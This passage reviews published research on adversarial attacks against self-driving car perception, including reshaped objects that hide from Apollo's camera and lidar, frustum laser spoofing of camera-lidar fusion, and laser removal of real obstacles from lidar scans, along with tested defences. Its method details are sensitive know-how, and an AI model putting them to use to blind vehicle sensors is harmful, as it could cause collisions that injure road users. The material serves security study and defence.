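Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested this assumption with an attack called MSF-ADV (MSF stands for multi-sensor fusion). They used a computer to reshape ordinary objects, such as traffic cones, until Apollo's camera and lidar networks both failed to detect them. Both sensors record a real object, and the error comes from the networks that interpret the data. The attack uses no laser and creates no false points.

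The attack was white-box. The researchers came from the University of Michigan, the University of California, Irvine, and several other institutions, including Baidu Research, part of the company that develops Apollo.

Even if one sensor is correct, the car may not use a fusion rule that gives the right answer. If the camera reports an obstacle and the lidar does not, the software has to choose between them. Accepting every obstacle that either sensor reports protects against hidden obstacles but lets in fake ones. Requiring both sensors to agree has the opposite effect. No rule can recover an obstacle that neither sensor reports, and the researchers tried to create this situation.

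### LiDAR-Adv, a forerunner for lidar alone

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, had already hidden objects from Apollo's lidar network. Two of them worked at Baidu Research. Their method, LiDAR-Adv, starts with a cube and moves points on its surface until Apollo 2.0 no longer detects the object. It differs from the similarly named Adv-LiDAR spoofing attack.

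The researchers took the laser beam directions from a recorded road scan. For each beam, they calculated where it would first hit the cube and removed the background points that the cube would block. The edited scan therefore followed the rules of occlusion.

The researchers tested cubes of two sizes, each at 45 combinations of position and orientation. The attack hid the 50 cm cube in 32 cases (71%) and the 75 cm cube in 23 (51%). The larger cube was probably harder to hide because more beams hit it. A simpler search, which made random changes and kept the best results, hid the smaller cube in 28 cases and the larger in 16. This search required the network's output scores but not its internal parameters.

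For the physical test, the team optimised a single shape for many positions and orientations, printed it at full size and put it on a road. They drove past it with a Velodyne HDL-64E lidar and ran the recorded scans through Apollo, which missed the object in all 36 scans. Apollo detected a plain box of the same size in 12 of 18 scans. The scan counts differ because the car drove at different speeds.

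Apollo missed even the plain box a third of the time, but 36 misses in a row would have been very unlikely if the printed object had been no harder to detect. The scans came from a drive past one object and were probably similar to one another, so they amount to far fewer than 36 independent trials. Still, the test used unedited lidar data from a moving car, unlike the spoofing experiments of 2019 and 2020.

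### How Apollo combines camera and lidar

By version 3.5, Apollo had added cameras to its earlier lidar-radar fusion. According to Apollo's *Perception*, the software could use five cameras, two radars and four lidars. Toschi, Sanic and colleagues (2019) describe separate camera and lidar branches that each detect and track obstacles, and a final component that merges their results. Engineers call this rule-based fusion because ordinary program code does the merging.

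Apollo's published fusion code from this generation compares each new detection with its list of tracked objects. It looks first for an object that the same sensor has already matched, and then for the nearest one. A match updates the object's position, shape and type, and the estimated likelihood that it exists. A detection with no match starts a new track, unless it comes from the front radar.

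The code also treats the last lidar detection as valid for 0.25 seconds and the last camera detection as valid for 0.75 seconds. Before adding an object to the final list, the software checks which sensors have detected it recently, along with details such as its type and how often the software has tracked it.

Either sensor can therefore start a track without a detection from the other, but the final check determines whether the object reaches the planning software. An attacker who fools only the lidar cannot be sure that the object will disappear from the list, but one who fools both sensors does not need to know the rules.

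### Why the attack changes an object's shape

Earlier attacks on cameras used stickers, posters or paint. These change an object's colour but barely affect where laser beams hit it, so they have little effect on a lidar. Lasers can disturb cameras too, but no one had shown that the lasers used for lidar spoofing could fool a camera-based detector in a self-driving car. An attacker could combine a sticker with a laser, but this would cost more and require precise coordination.

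A dent or bulge in the object changes both where the lidar's beams land and how the object's outline and shading appear in a camera image. Cao and colleagues did not change the object's colour because an odd pattern would make it more conspicuous and harder to print.

The attack represents the object as a mesh, a surface made of flat faces that meet at corner points called vertices. It moves the vertices to solve

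minimise the average over *t* of [*L*ₐ(*t*(*S′*)) + *λL*ᵣ(*S′*, *S*)] subject to Δ(*S′*, *S*) ≤ *ε*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *S* is the original object and *S′* is the reshaped one.
- *t* is a small random turn or shift, which makes the shape work from more than one viewpoint.
- *L*ₐ measures how confidently the networks detect the object.
- *L*ᵣ penalises shapes that would be hard to print or would extend below the road.
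- *λ* sets the weight of that penalty.
- Δ measures how far the vertices have moved, and *ε* is the limit.

At each step, the software adds the object to a photograph and a lidar scan of the same road. It calculates where the lidar beams would hit the object's surface and draws the object as the camera would see it, using the measured positions of the two sensors to keep the views consistent. Both calculations are differentiable, so they provide the gradient that the optimiser needs.

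With rule-based fusion, *L*ₐ is the sum of the camera and lidar networks' confidences at the object's position. The search continues until neither network detects the object, so it does not have to model the fusion rules.

### Points that are either in a cell or not

Apollo's grid makes this search difficult because a lidar point is either inside a cell or outside it. If a vertex moves by a millimetre, the points on the surface usually stay in the same cells and the point count does not change. If a point does cross a boundary, the count jumps by one. The slope of the count is therefore zero almost everywhere, which gives an optimiser no direction in which to move the vertex.

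Adv-LiDAR's blending of neighbouring cells worked for a pattern that moved as a unit. MSF-ADV needs a more general solution because each lidar point on a reshaped object can move differently. It gives each point partial membership of the eight nearest cells in 3D space. For a cell of length *L*, width *W* and height *H*, the membership is

*p* = (1 − *d*ₓ / *L*) × (1 − *d*ᵧ / *W*) × (1 − *d*_z / *H*)

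In the simplest version, *d*ₓ, *d*ᵧ and *d*_z are the point's distances from the cell's centre along the three axes. This version gives the optimiser a slope to follow but is inaccurate. In the researchers' example, a point inside a cubic cell gets a membership of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 instead of the correct value of 1.

They improved it by replacing the straight-line distance with an S-shaped curve. Along the length of the cell, the new distance is

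*d*ₓ = *L*/2 + (*L*/2) × tanh(*μ*(|*x* − *x*₀| − *L*/2))

Here *x* is the point's position, *x*₀ is the centre of the cell, and *μ* sets how steep the curve is. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The table shows the membership along one direction for a cell 1 unit long, with *μ* set to 10 for illustration.

| Distance from the cell's centre | Correct value | Simple version | S-shaped curve |
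|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.002 |

The curve is close to the correct value except near the boundary, where it changes gradually. Adding up all the points' memberships in a cell gives a smooth count for that cell. Multiplying each membership by the point's height, adding the results and dividing by the count gives a smooth mean height. The other features in Apollo's grid are computed in similar ways. LiDAR-Adv had used an earlier version of this approximation.

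The attack's success depended on how steep the curve was. In a test on 20 scenes, it succeeded every time with the researchers' chosen value of *μ*, but only 75% of the time with a value ten times smaller and 60% with one ten times larger. This is probably because a shallow curve approximates the grid too poorly, while a steep one has almost no slope at most points.

### Keeping the object printable and ordinary

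An optimiser that could move every vertex freely might produce a spiky object that no one could print and any driver would notice. The penalty *L*ᵣ discourages this:

*L*ᵣ = Σ ‖Δ*v*ᵢ − Δ*v*ⱼ‖² + *β*(*z′* − *z*)²

The sum covers pairs of neighbouring vertices, and Δ*v* is how far each one has moved. Neighbours that move together add nothing to the penalty, so the surface stays fairly smooth. The last term, weighted by *β*, compares the lowest point of the new object, *z′*, with that of the original, *z*, and keeps the object from sinking into the road.

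For traffic cones, the smoothness term reduced the share of faces that cut through other faces from 89% to 14% without making the attack less successful.

The limit *ε* was 2 cm along each axis, so a vertex could move at most about 3.5 cm overall. Vertices on the cones moved about 3.3 cm on average, close to that maximum. Against the Apollo 5.5 networks, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 93% with a limit of 1 cm and to 76% with a limit of half a centimetre.

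The team also showed 105 people road photographs with different cones digitally added. About 60% considered the reshaped cone a valid traffic cone, roughly the same as for the normal one. Fewer accepted two cones with ordinary damage. But about 40% rejected even the normal cone, possibly because its colour and shading did not match the photograph, so the survey is weak evidence about how a printed cone would look on a real road.

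### Results on 100 scenes for each object

The researchers tested the attack in four settings. None of them combined a full-size object, both real sensors and a car driving itself.

| Test | Camera data | Lidar data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI road scenes | recorded, object added by software | recorded, object added by software | both networks missed the object in 91% to 100% of scenes |
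| Road test with a real vehicle | not tested | real | network missed the object in 107 of 108 scans |
| Miniature road | real | real, enlarged by software | both networks missed the object at 17 or 18 of 20 positions |
| Driving simulation | simulated | simulated | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

For the KITTI test, the team used a traffic cone 1 m tall, a bench and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in. In 100 scenes, they placed each object 7 m ahead, about the braking distance at 25 mph. They tested lidar networks from Apollo 2.5 and 5.5, and camera networks from Apollo 5.5 and Autoware.AI, which used a general-purpose detector called YOLO v3. This gave four combinations of camera and lidar.

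The team tested the cone and the bench on two combinations of networks each, and the attack hid both objects in every scene. It hid the toy car in 91% to 97% of scenes, with the lowest rate on the pair of Apollo 5.5 networks. An attack counted as successful only if both networks missed the object, so these results apply however a system combines their outputs.

The optimisation was essential. Random bumps of about the same size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best shapes found so far, succeeded in 9%, although it tried twice as many shapes.

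The team chose only scenes in which the fusion system detected the normal object. In later defence tests, they counted a normal object as detected if either sensor found it. If they used the same rule to choose the scenes, one network may already have missed the object in some of them, so the attack would have had to fool only the other. The published success rates do not show how often this happened.

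All three objects were also fairly small. The researchers avoided full-size cars because printing one is hard. They wrote on their project page (*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*) that the attack exploits networks' difficulty with small objects. The results are strong evidence that a single object can fool both sensors, but they do not show that the attack could hide a car or a lorry.

To test different distances, the researchers put the cone at random positions 5 to 35 m ahead. It escaped detection about 96% of the time on average when the search had allowed for different viewpoints, and about 80% when it had not. A moving car gets many chances to detect the cone, though. At 30 km/h and ten scans a second, it takes about 34 scans to go from 35 m to 7 m away. If each scan had an independent 96% chance of missing the cone, all 34 would miss it only about a quarter of the time. Misses in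 neighbouring scans are probably correlated, so the true figure could be much higher, but tests on single scenes cannot measure it.

### Transfer between fusion systems

The team tested toy cars made for one combination of networks on the other combinations to see whether an attacker could target an unfamiliar system. The average success rate was about 75%.

This overstates how well the attack transfers to completely new software. Two lidar networks and two camera networks make four combinations, so there are 12 possible transfers from one combination to another. If the team tested all 12, eight required the attack to fool only one new network. The success rate for the other four, in which both networks were new, could be much lower than the average.

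The project page says that results from two open-source systems may not generalize. It also describes an attacker who can read the networks' outputs but not their internal parameters. The genetic algorithm represents this case. It had a 9% success rate and took about four hours of computing, about as long as the white-box attack.

### Tests with printed objects

The researchers ran the road test early in the project, while they still had access to a car with an HDL-64E lidar. They printed a reshaped 75 cm cube that looked like a rock and drove around it on a quiet road. The Apollo 2.5 lidar network detected it in one of 108 scans, but detected a plain cube in 84 of 99.

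This test is a larger version of the LiDAR-Adv road test, and the plain cube makes a better comparison because Apollo usually detected it. The test shows that a shape designed on a computer can still fool the lidar network after being printed and scanned. The paper reports only lidar results, so the test provides no evidence about fusion. The project page also lists a camera network for this test, but an earlier page, *3D Adversarial Object against MSF-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, describes the road experiments as lidar-only too.

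After losing access to the car, the team built a miniature road from printed sheets of paper. They printed cones at about one-seventh of full size, photographed them with an iPhone 8 Plus and scanned them with a VLP-16. They then used software to enlarge the lidar measurements to full scale. The team tried 20 positions, equivalent to 3 to 3.5 m from the car.

The Apollo 5.5 networks detected the normal cone at 19 positions and missed the reshaped cone at 18. When the researchers replaced the lidar network with the one from Apollo 2.5 and kept the same camera network, the system detected the normal cone at 16 positions and missed the reshaped one at 17. They had not designed the cone for the Apollo 2.5 network, so this was also a small test of whether the attack transfers to another lidar network.

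The miniature test is the only one in which real sensors recorded a printed object for both networks. Its 18 successes at 20 positions are compatible with a true rate of roughly 68% to 99%. The team also chose the area where the system detected the normal cone most often, which makes the comparison clearer but leaves out most of the road.

The printed cone's small scale is a further weakness. If the team kept the 2 cm limit, each vertex on the printed cone could move only 3 mm in any direction. Enlarging the scan also enlarges measurement errors, so a 1 cm error becomes almost 7 cm. But the networks usually detected the normal cone, which went through the same process, so sensor noise alone probably does not explain the result.

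### Collisions in simulation

The researchers then ran Apollo 5.0 in LGSVL, a driving simulator. The simulated car drove along a single-lane road at 30 km/h towards a cone in the middle of the lane. Apollo had to detect the cone from camera and lidar data that the simulator generated.

The car hit the reshaped cone in all 100 runs but stopped in time in all 100 runs with a normal cone. In the logs, both networks missed the reshaped cone in every frame, so repeated chances to detect it did not help on this road with this cone.

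The 100 runs differed only slightly, because of randomness in the simulator and delayed or lost sensor messages, so they show that the collision was repeatable but don't test it across different traffic situations. The simulator's images and scans are also cleaner than real ones, and the researchers had designed the cone using similar rendered data. The researchers did not try the full attack on a real self-driving car because of the cost and danger.

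Hitting a normal traffic cone would rarely cause much harm, but the researchers argued that an attacker could make a much heavier object that looks like one. Brad Templeton's 2015 objection also applies here, since anyone can put a dangerous object on a road. On the project page, the researchers answer that a human driver could see the reshaped cone, so the failure is specific to self-driving software. They add that a separate emergency braking system might prevent some crashes, but that such systems often fail in tests.

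### Defences

The team tested four ways of cleaning up the sensor data before it reaches the Apollo 5.5 networks. They reduced its numerical precision, smoothed it, compressed the images as JPEG files, and passed them through a network that reconstructs them. Smoothing worked best, lowering the attack's success rate with the cone from 100% to 66% without affecting detection of normal cones.

Stronger processing eventually made the results worse because the networks began to miss normal objects as well. The researchers also noted that attackers can bypass all four methods by designing an attack around the defence, but they did not test this.

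The team could retrain only YOLO v3, because Baidu had not released Apollo's training data. Adding reshaped benches to the training images reduced the attack's success rate to 69%, and the system still detected every normal bench. The team also tried adversarial training, which creates new attacks as the network learns. This reduced the rate only to 95%, perhaps because the team had to use a short, weak version of the attack to save computing time.

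They also suggested adding more sensors. Cameras and lidars in different places on the car would see the object from different angles, so its shape would have to avoid detection from all of them at once. Radar might also help, although the object's shape affects radar echoes too. In Apollo's published fusion code, the front radar cannot start a new track, so with that setting a radar detection alone would not add the cone to the list. A later study, *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, presents an attack that uses a single type of object against lidar, camera and radar together.

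By 18 May 2021, the team had notified 31 companies that develop or test self-driving vehicles. Nineteen had replied, and most were still investigating whether the attack affected them. Baidu has since changed both networks, moving to PointPillars for lidar and, according to *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), to a new detector called SMOKE for the camera. The 2021 results do not show whether the same objects would fool the new networks.

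The team also left out fusion systems in which a neural network combines the camera and lidar data. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) examined these systems and found that a specially designed object placed on a car could hide the car, mainly by corrupting the image features. Other researchers attacked fusion systems by spoofing only the lidar, either adding false points or, as in *You Can't See Me*, removing real ones.

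## 2021 to 2022: laser spoofing against camera-lidar fusion

The printed objects of MSF-ADV fooled the camera and lidar networks together, but a laser aimed at the lidar changes only the lidar data. In a car that also has a camera, the camera might expose the false vehicle because the image doesn't show it. Hallyburton and colleagues tested this in the Duke-led study that also re-examined CARLO. The study was released in 2021 and presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2022. Fusion stopped most of the earlier attacks but not the researchers' new frustum attack, which places the false points in line with a real vehicle.

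### Fake cars on an empty road

The researchers repeated the 2020 attack on four fusion detectors and the three lidar-only detectors. The table shows the results and also includes Apollo, the eighth system in the study. The last column shows the share of frustum attacks that still worked after CARLO checked the detections.

| System | Use of the camera | Fake car on empty road | Frustum attack despite CARLO |
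|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | none | high success with 60 or more points | 100% |
| PointRCNN | none | high success with 60 or more points | 99.9% |
| PIXOR | none | high success with 60 or more points | 92.3% |
| Frustum PointNets | finds cars in the image first | generally below 5% | 99.76% |
| Frustum ConvNet | finds cars in the image first | generally below 5% | 100% |
| AVOD | combines image and lidar features | generally below 5% | 100% |
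| EPNet | combines image and lidar features | vulnerable | 99.9% |
| Apollo | merges separate detections | not reported | not reported |

Frustum PointNets and Frustum ConvNet show most clearly why fusion helped. They draw a box around each car in the image, then search for the car among the lidar points inside that box's frustum. If the image shows only empty road, they draw no box, so they never process the false points.

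EPNet was the exception among the four fusion detectors, but it was unreliable even without an attack. Nearly 40% of its detections on normal KITTI scans were false, and it made more than twice as many false detections as AVOD. Its result may be due more to this unreliability than to a problem with fusion.

### A wrong distance that fits the image

A single camera records the direction of an object but does not measure its distance. For a point at distance *d* ahead, *s* to the side and *h* above the camera, the position in the image is

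*u* = *f* × *s* / *d*

*v* = *f* × *h* / *d*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels. Multiplying *d*, *s* and *h* by the same number leaves *u* and *v* unchanged, so every point along a line of sight lands on the same pixel.

If *f* is 700 pixels and a car 1.6 m wide is 20 m ahead, its rear edges are 0.8 m to either side of the centre line and appear 28 pixels from the centre of the image. False lidar points that an attacker adds 25 m ahead, up to 1 m to either side, also fall within 28 pixels of the centre. When the software projects the lidar points onto the image, the false points land on a real car, so the image gives the software no reason to reject them.

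An object's size in the image gives a weak clue to its distance. An object 56 pixels wide would be 2 m wide at a distance of 25 m, which is possible for a vehicle, but 2.8 m wide at 35 m, which is implausible for a car. A system could use size in this way, but a plain box in the image does not itself give the distance.

The attack can make the detector report a second car at the false distance, miss the real car, or do both, so that the car appears to have moved. In one example, a real car 25 m away returned 238 lidar points. The researchers added 20 points in a random cluster about 7 m behind it, and Frustum PointNets placed the car at the false points. This detector is designed to find one object per frustum, so it missed the real car. It is unclear why the detector placed the car at the 20 false points instead of the 238 real ones, and the researchers left the question to future work.

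The attack is black-box, but it requires an attacker to know roughly where a real vehicle is, which the 2020 attack did not.

### Success rates on KITTI

For the main evaluation, the team targeted every car that a detector found in KITTI's unaltered validation scans. It simulated 2 to 200 false points at distances from 10 m in front of the car to 30 m behind it. This came to more than 75 million simulated attacks across the seven detectors other than Apollo.

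The researchers called a car "attackable" if at least one combination of distance and number of points worked. When the goal was to create a false car, nearly 100% of cars 15 to 40 m away were attackable on all seven detectors, and this stayed true up to 60 m on every detector except Frustum ConvNet. Hiding the real car was harder, but about half of the cars 35 m away could be hidden on every detector except EPNet.

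The rate levelled off at about 60 points, and the smallest number that worked averaged fewer than 20 for nearly all the detectors. At the best distance, two points were sometimes enough.

These percentages measure whether a successful attack exists, not how often a given attempt succeeds. The team ran about 11 million attacks per detector. If it used the usual 3,769 validation scans, that is about 2,900 per scan, so each car probably faced hundreds of attempts, and one success was enough for it to count. An attacker on the road could not make that many. At fixed settings, attacks on AVOD generally worked better on more distant cars. They rarely worked when the false points were very close to the real car, because the detector then reported a single object.

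The simulation also depended on how the lidar reports echoes. Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues at Duke and Michigan note in a 2023 follow-up, *Partial-Information, Longitudinal Cyber Attacks on Sensing in Autonomy*, that the frustum study assumed a lidar reporting two echoes per pulse, a mode uncommon in self-driving cars. With one echo per pulse, each false point would replace a real one. Losing 20 of a car's 238 real points would matter little, but 200 false points would replace most of them.

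### Why the spoofing defences missed it

When the false points are behind a real car, the real car blocks most of the beams, so CARLO finds few that passed through the fake car. The fake car looks like an ordinary car partly hidden by another.

The team tested the defences only with false points 5 to 16 m behind the real car, so the near-perfect evasion rates in the table do not cover a fake car that appears between the victim and the car ahead. CARLO should catch false points in front of the real car more easily, because the real car's own points would then lie behind the fake. If 60 false points were in front of a car with 238 real points, up to 80% of the points in the frustum would be behind the fake box.

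SVF did slightly better than CARLO, but 90.3% of the attacks still worked on a version of PointPillars that the team had retrained with SVF. In the front view that SVF uses, the false points overlap a real car.

The researchers also rebuilt Shadow-Catcher, a defence that examines the region behind a detected object, where a solid body should leave a gap in the scan. Between 57.8% and 90.5% of attacks on the four fusion detectors still worked. The rebuilt defence also rejected 64% to 97% of the real objects in these tests, which would make it unusable. Shadow-Catcher's developers had reported much better results, but Hallyburton and colleagues said the developers had tuned the method on their test data and used hand-labelled boxes instead of a detector's output.

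A fourth defence, LIFE, compares camera and lidar data directly. The team did not run it, but argued that it would fail because it does much of the comparison in the two-dimensional image, where the false points agree with the real car. LIFE's developers had reported that it often missed false points behind or very near real objects.

### Errors that persist through tracking

Tracking software can filter out brief errors, so a false distance usually has to last for several scans and change believably before it affects driving.

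Hallyburton and colleagues tested this with Frustum PointNets and a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts an object's next position and corrects the prediction with each new detection. Their tracker received five detections a second and accepted one only if

*z*ᵀ*Q*⁻¹*z* ≤ *τ*

where *z* is the gap between the predicted and detected positions, *Q* describes how large that gap normally is, and *τ* is set so that 99% of genuine detections pass. In one dimension, if the typical error were 0.5 m, the filter would accept a gap of up to about 1.3 m. An attacker can stay within such a limit by moving the false points gradually. Each accepted detection also changes the predicted speed, so the next false position looks more natural.

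In one case study, the real car was 35 m away across an intersection. The team added ten clusters of 65 points over two seconds, moving them to make a car seem to accelerate towards the victim. The detector and tracker accepted eight of the ten. By the end, the predicted path led to a collision in just over a second.

In the other case, a car was following another at motorway speed and was already tracking it. Five clusters of 60 points, moved steadily farther away over one second, made the tracker show the car ahead accelerating away. The researchers concluded that adaptive cruise control would speed up and close in on the real car. That conclusion follows from the false track, but the case study did not include a working cruise controller.

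Both cases show that the tracker's consistency check can accept a planned sequence of errors. Each case is a single scene that the researchers chose, so the results don't show how often the attack would succeed in ordinary traffic.

### Laser tests and Apollo

The team tested the placement of the points with real hardware. It fired a laser at a VLP-16 from behind a target car and moved a cluster of false points nearer and farther along the line of sight, then repeated this while the car moved. According to the project site for Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues' *frustum attack*, the false points kept a consistent position relative to the moving target.

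The lidar and the laser equipment stayed still in both tests. A dangerous attack would usually require targeting a moving vehicle, and the researchers acknowledged that no one had fully demonstrated the necessary tracking and aiming. They gave no detection rates for the laser recordings, so the success rates come entirely from points added in software.

For Apollo, the team used LGSVL, the driving simulator from the MSF-ADV study, with a simulated 32-beam lidar and a high-definition camera. The study does not give the Apollo version. The researchers could not alter the sensor data while the simulator was running, so they recorded a normal drive, added the false points to the recording, ran Apollo on the result, and replayed its control commands in the simulator.

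The simulated car was following another vehicle when the false points appeared between them. Apollo reported a new object close ahead and braked to a stop in its lane, although its camera software still detected the real car. The test shows that the error can pass through Apollo's perception and planning to its control commands. But the test covered only one scene, and the sensor data did not change when the car braked.

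The researchers had also wanted to place a fake behind the real car, where the detectors were more vulnerable, but could not because Apollo had little ability to take evasive action. It did not swerve even when they gave it correct data about a car driving straight at it.

It is also unclear whether the false points needed to line up with a real car to fool Apollo. In the follow-up, the team ran Apollo 7.0 with camera-lidar fusion in another simulator, Carla, and altered the lidar data in software, as malware might. Apollo braked hard for a false object in an empty lane. A later version of that study, *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), suggests that Apollo relies much more on its lidar than on its camera. Apollo's earlier fusion code could also start tracking an object from a lidar detection alone. The protection the team found in Frustum PointNets and AVOD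 therefore does not seem to extend to Apollo.

### Giving the camera a distance to check

The follow-up explains how a fused tracker can accept an object that only one sensor detects. Many trackers keep a score *L* for each object, the logarithm of the odds that it is real. A detection raises the score, and a miss changes it by

Δ*L* = log(1 − *P*)

where *P* is the sensor's normal chance of detecting a real object. If *P* is 0.9 for the camera, each miss costs about 2.3. If each matching lidar detection adds 3, an object that the camera never detects still gains 0.7 per scan. Starting from even odds, the tracker would be 99.9% confident in it after ten scans.

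One of the team's defences keeps a separate score for each sensor and flags an object when the two scores diverge too much. The other uses a network to estimate distance from a single image. This defence tracks camera and lidar objects separately in 3D and compares the tracks, so it can detect when the two sensors give different distances for an object.

The table shows the share of 36 KITTI and 135 nuScenes scenes that became unsafe when the team altered the lidar data. A scene counted as unsafe if the attack changed the number of apparent collision risks in at least one frame.

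| | Fake car, KITTI | Fake car, nuScenes | Frustum attack, KITTI | Frustum attack, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 97% | 100% | 65% | 67% |
| Ordinary fusion | 56% | 36% | 60% | 57% |
| Separate sensor scores | 25% | 22% | 35% | 41% |
| Distance from the camera | 3% | 2% | 0% | 1% |

Ordinary fusion reduced the danger from a fake car on its own but did little against the frustum attack. The 56% is far above the 5% in the 2021 study, partly because this system merged separate detections in a tracker, as Apollo does, and partly because an attack counted after just one bad frame.

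The near-zero figures in the last row count false dangers but not real ones that the car missed. That omission matters because this defence discards an object when the sensors disagree. Under the frustum attack on KITTI, it lost an average of 0.41 more real objects per frame than without an attack, compared with 0.28 for ordinary fusion.

Two cameras with overlapping views could measure distance more directly. Duke's Pratt School of Engineering announced the frustum study in *WARNING* (2022), where Hallyburton called such stereo cameras a more reliable check but said covering a whole car would take several sets. Miroslav Pajic, who leads the Duke lab, suggested that nearby cars could also share data. He saw little risk of someone setting up lasers to trick passing cars on a motorway, but more risk in military settings or if hackers could add false lidar points without a laser.

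Fusion can catch a lidar error only when the camera image conflicts with it. An image of empty road conflicts with a fake car, but the box that detection software draws around a real car in the image is consistent with many distances, so a false lidar distance can go unnoticed. Even with a second distance measurement, the software still has to determine which sensor is wrong, and Hallyburton said that no one had sufficiently validated software for doing this.

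## 2021 to 2023: erasing real obstacles from the scan

The frustum attack sometimes hid a real car by adding false points that misled the detector. Two teams went on to use lidar spoofing to remove a real obstacle's own points. Researchers at Imperial College London proposed this in 2021 and tested it in software. Michigan and its partners then found a way to make the points disappear before they reach the detector, and demonstrated it with a laser and a slowly moving car.

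### Moving an obstacle's points behind it

When a lidar reports one echo per pulse, each false point replaces a real one. In *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021), Hau, Co and colleagues used this to hide obstacles. If a false echo is stronger than the echo from a pedestrian and arrives later, the lidar records a point behind the pedestrian instead of on them. If an attacker displaces enough points, the detector may not recognise the pedestrian from the points that remain.

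The researchers assumed that an attacker could spoof up to 200 points within 10°, the capability Sun and colleagues had reported in 2020. Their software chose points on the obstacle at random within that angle and pushed each one back along its beam by a random distance. The attack needs no access to the detector, but the attacker has to know exactly where the obstacle is relative to the lidar.

They edited KITTI's 3,769 validation scans and ran the detectors PointRCNN and Point-GNN on them. Point-GNN represents the point cloud as a network of linked points. The table gives average precision for objects of moderate difficulty.

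| | PointRCNN, no attack | PointRCNN, 200 points moved | Point-GNN, no attack | Point-GNN, 200 points moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 78.61% | 31.05% | 88.82% | 28.01% |
| Pedestrians | 54.88% | 19.02% | 70.34% | 26.64% |
| Cyclists | 56.33% | 9.43% | 64.44% | 3.66% |

Moving only ten points lowered PointRCNN's result for cars to 65.09%. Cyclists and pedestrians are smaller than cars and return fewer points, so the same 200 points are a larger share of their total.

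The attack was much weaker on obstacles within about 11 m. An attacker who can move 200 points could move only about 10% of the points on a car 5 to 8 m ahead, but all of the points on a car 40 to 50 m away. Hau and colleagues argue that a fast car also needs to detect distant obstacles. They left tests with real hardware to future work.

### How a near echo erases a distant one

*You Can't See Me*, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2023, describes an attack that places false points right next to the lidar, called the Physical Removal Attack. The researchers came from Michigan, the University of Florida and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo. Sara Rampazzi, who had moved from Michigan to Florida, led the work, according to the University of Florida's *Laser attack blinds autonomous vehicles, deleting pedestrians and confusing cars* (2022).

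For a single beam, the attack works like this:

1. The lidar sends out a pulse, and a weak echo returns from a pedestrian 10 m away.
2. The attacker's stronger pulse also reaches the sensor, timed to look like an echo from a few centimetres away.
3. The sensor keeps the stronger echo and drops the one from the pedestrian.
4. A minimum-distance filter deletes the remaining point because it is too close.

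The scan then contains neither the real point nor the false one. Repeating this across neighbouring beams leaves an empty wedge in the point cloud where the pedestrian should appear.

Each of these rules has a good reason. A pulse can produce several echoes if it clips the edge of one object and continues to another. All the spinning lidars the team listed keep the strongest echo by default, on the assumption that strong echoes usually come from nearby obstacles, which matter most to a car.

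Points very near the sensor are often useless because distance measurements can be inaccurate at that range, and rain or the car's own roof can cause stray reflections. Velodyne recommends ignoring anything within 1 m of the VLP-16. The team found that the sensor discards points within 40 cm. The standard driver, which passes sensor data to the rest of the system, also has a 40 cm limit by default, as does Autoware. Apollo's default for this sensor is 90 cm. Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues note in *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks in Autonomous Driving* that Autoware also deletes points that fall inside the car's own outline.

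The largest of these limits determines the size of the region where a false point will vanish. Setting the software's limits to zero would shrink the region but not remove it, because the sensor's internal filter would still operate, and a carmaker usually cannot change that filter.

The flaw is that the sensor chooses the strongest echo before anything checks whether that echo is too close to be useful. If the sensor discarded near echoes first, the pedestrian's echo would in principle remain.

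One of the team's tests complicates this explanation. The VLP-16 can report two echoes per pulse, the strongest and the last, and an echo from a distant object should arrive after a false one from beside the sensor. But when the researchers attacked a traffic cone with the sensor in this mode, the cone still disappeared. They said their pulses were so strong that the sensor captured only the false echoes. This does not fully explain why the sensor missed the later echo. A very strong pulse might briefly overload the detector, for example, in which case changing the order of the filters would not be enough.

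The researchers had to treat the sensor as a black box because its internal processing is proprietary. S. Hrushikesh Bhupathiraju, a doctoral student at Florida, said in Laser Focus World's *LiDAR sensors have fixable security vulnerability* that finding the cause of the lidar's behaviour was among the hardest parts of the work, since the filtering could happen at any of several layers.

### Why the attacker can ignore the detector

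The removal attack's false points never reach the detector, so an attacker doesn't need the network parameters that Adv-LiDAR used or the car-shaped patterns of 2020. The attacker does have to know how the lidar behaves and roughly how large the filtered region is, but can get this information from manuals and open-source code.

The attack also works despite the placement errors that limited the 2020 laser tests, because the spoofed points can be at any distance inside the filtered region. The attacker still has to predict the lidar's firing pattern, as in 2017, and keep the laser aimed at the sensor.

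### How wide a gap the laser could make

In indoor tests with a VLP-16 lidar 2.5 m from the laser, the team's equipment could reliably remove every point across 45°. At 80 points per degree, that is about 3,600 points per scan, 18 times as many as in 2020.

The removal became unreliable at wider angles, again because of the sensor's limited receiving angle and the weak edge of the laser spot. In outdoor tests, the removed area also shrank as the team moved the lidar away from the laser, up to 10 m. At 5 m, the attack removed fewer points in daylight than at night. Sunlight includes infrared light at the lidar's wavelength, which may interfere with the sensor.

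The attack angle sets how much of the road disappears. For an obstacle at distance *d* and an attack angle *θ*, the width of the hidden strip is

*w* = 2*d* × sin(*θ* / 2)

Erasing 10° of the scan hides a width of about 1.7 m at a distance of 10 m, just enough to cover the back of a car, but only 87 cm at 5 m. The same equipment can therefore hide a larger object when it is farther away, and an obstacle may come back into view as the self-driving car approaches.

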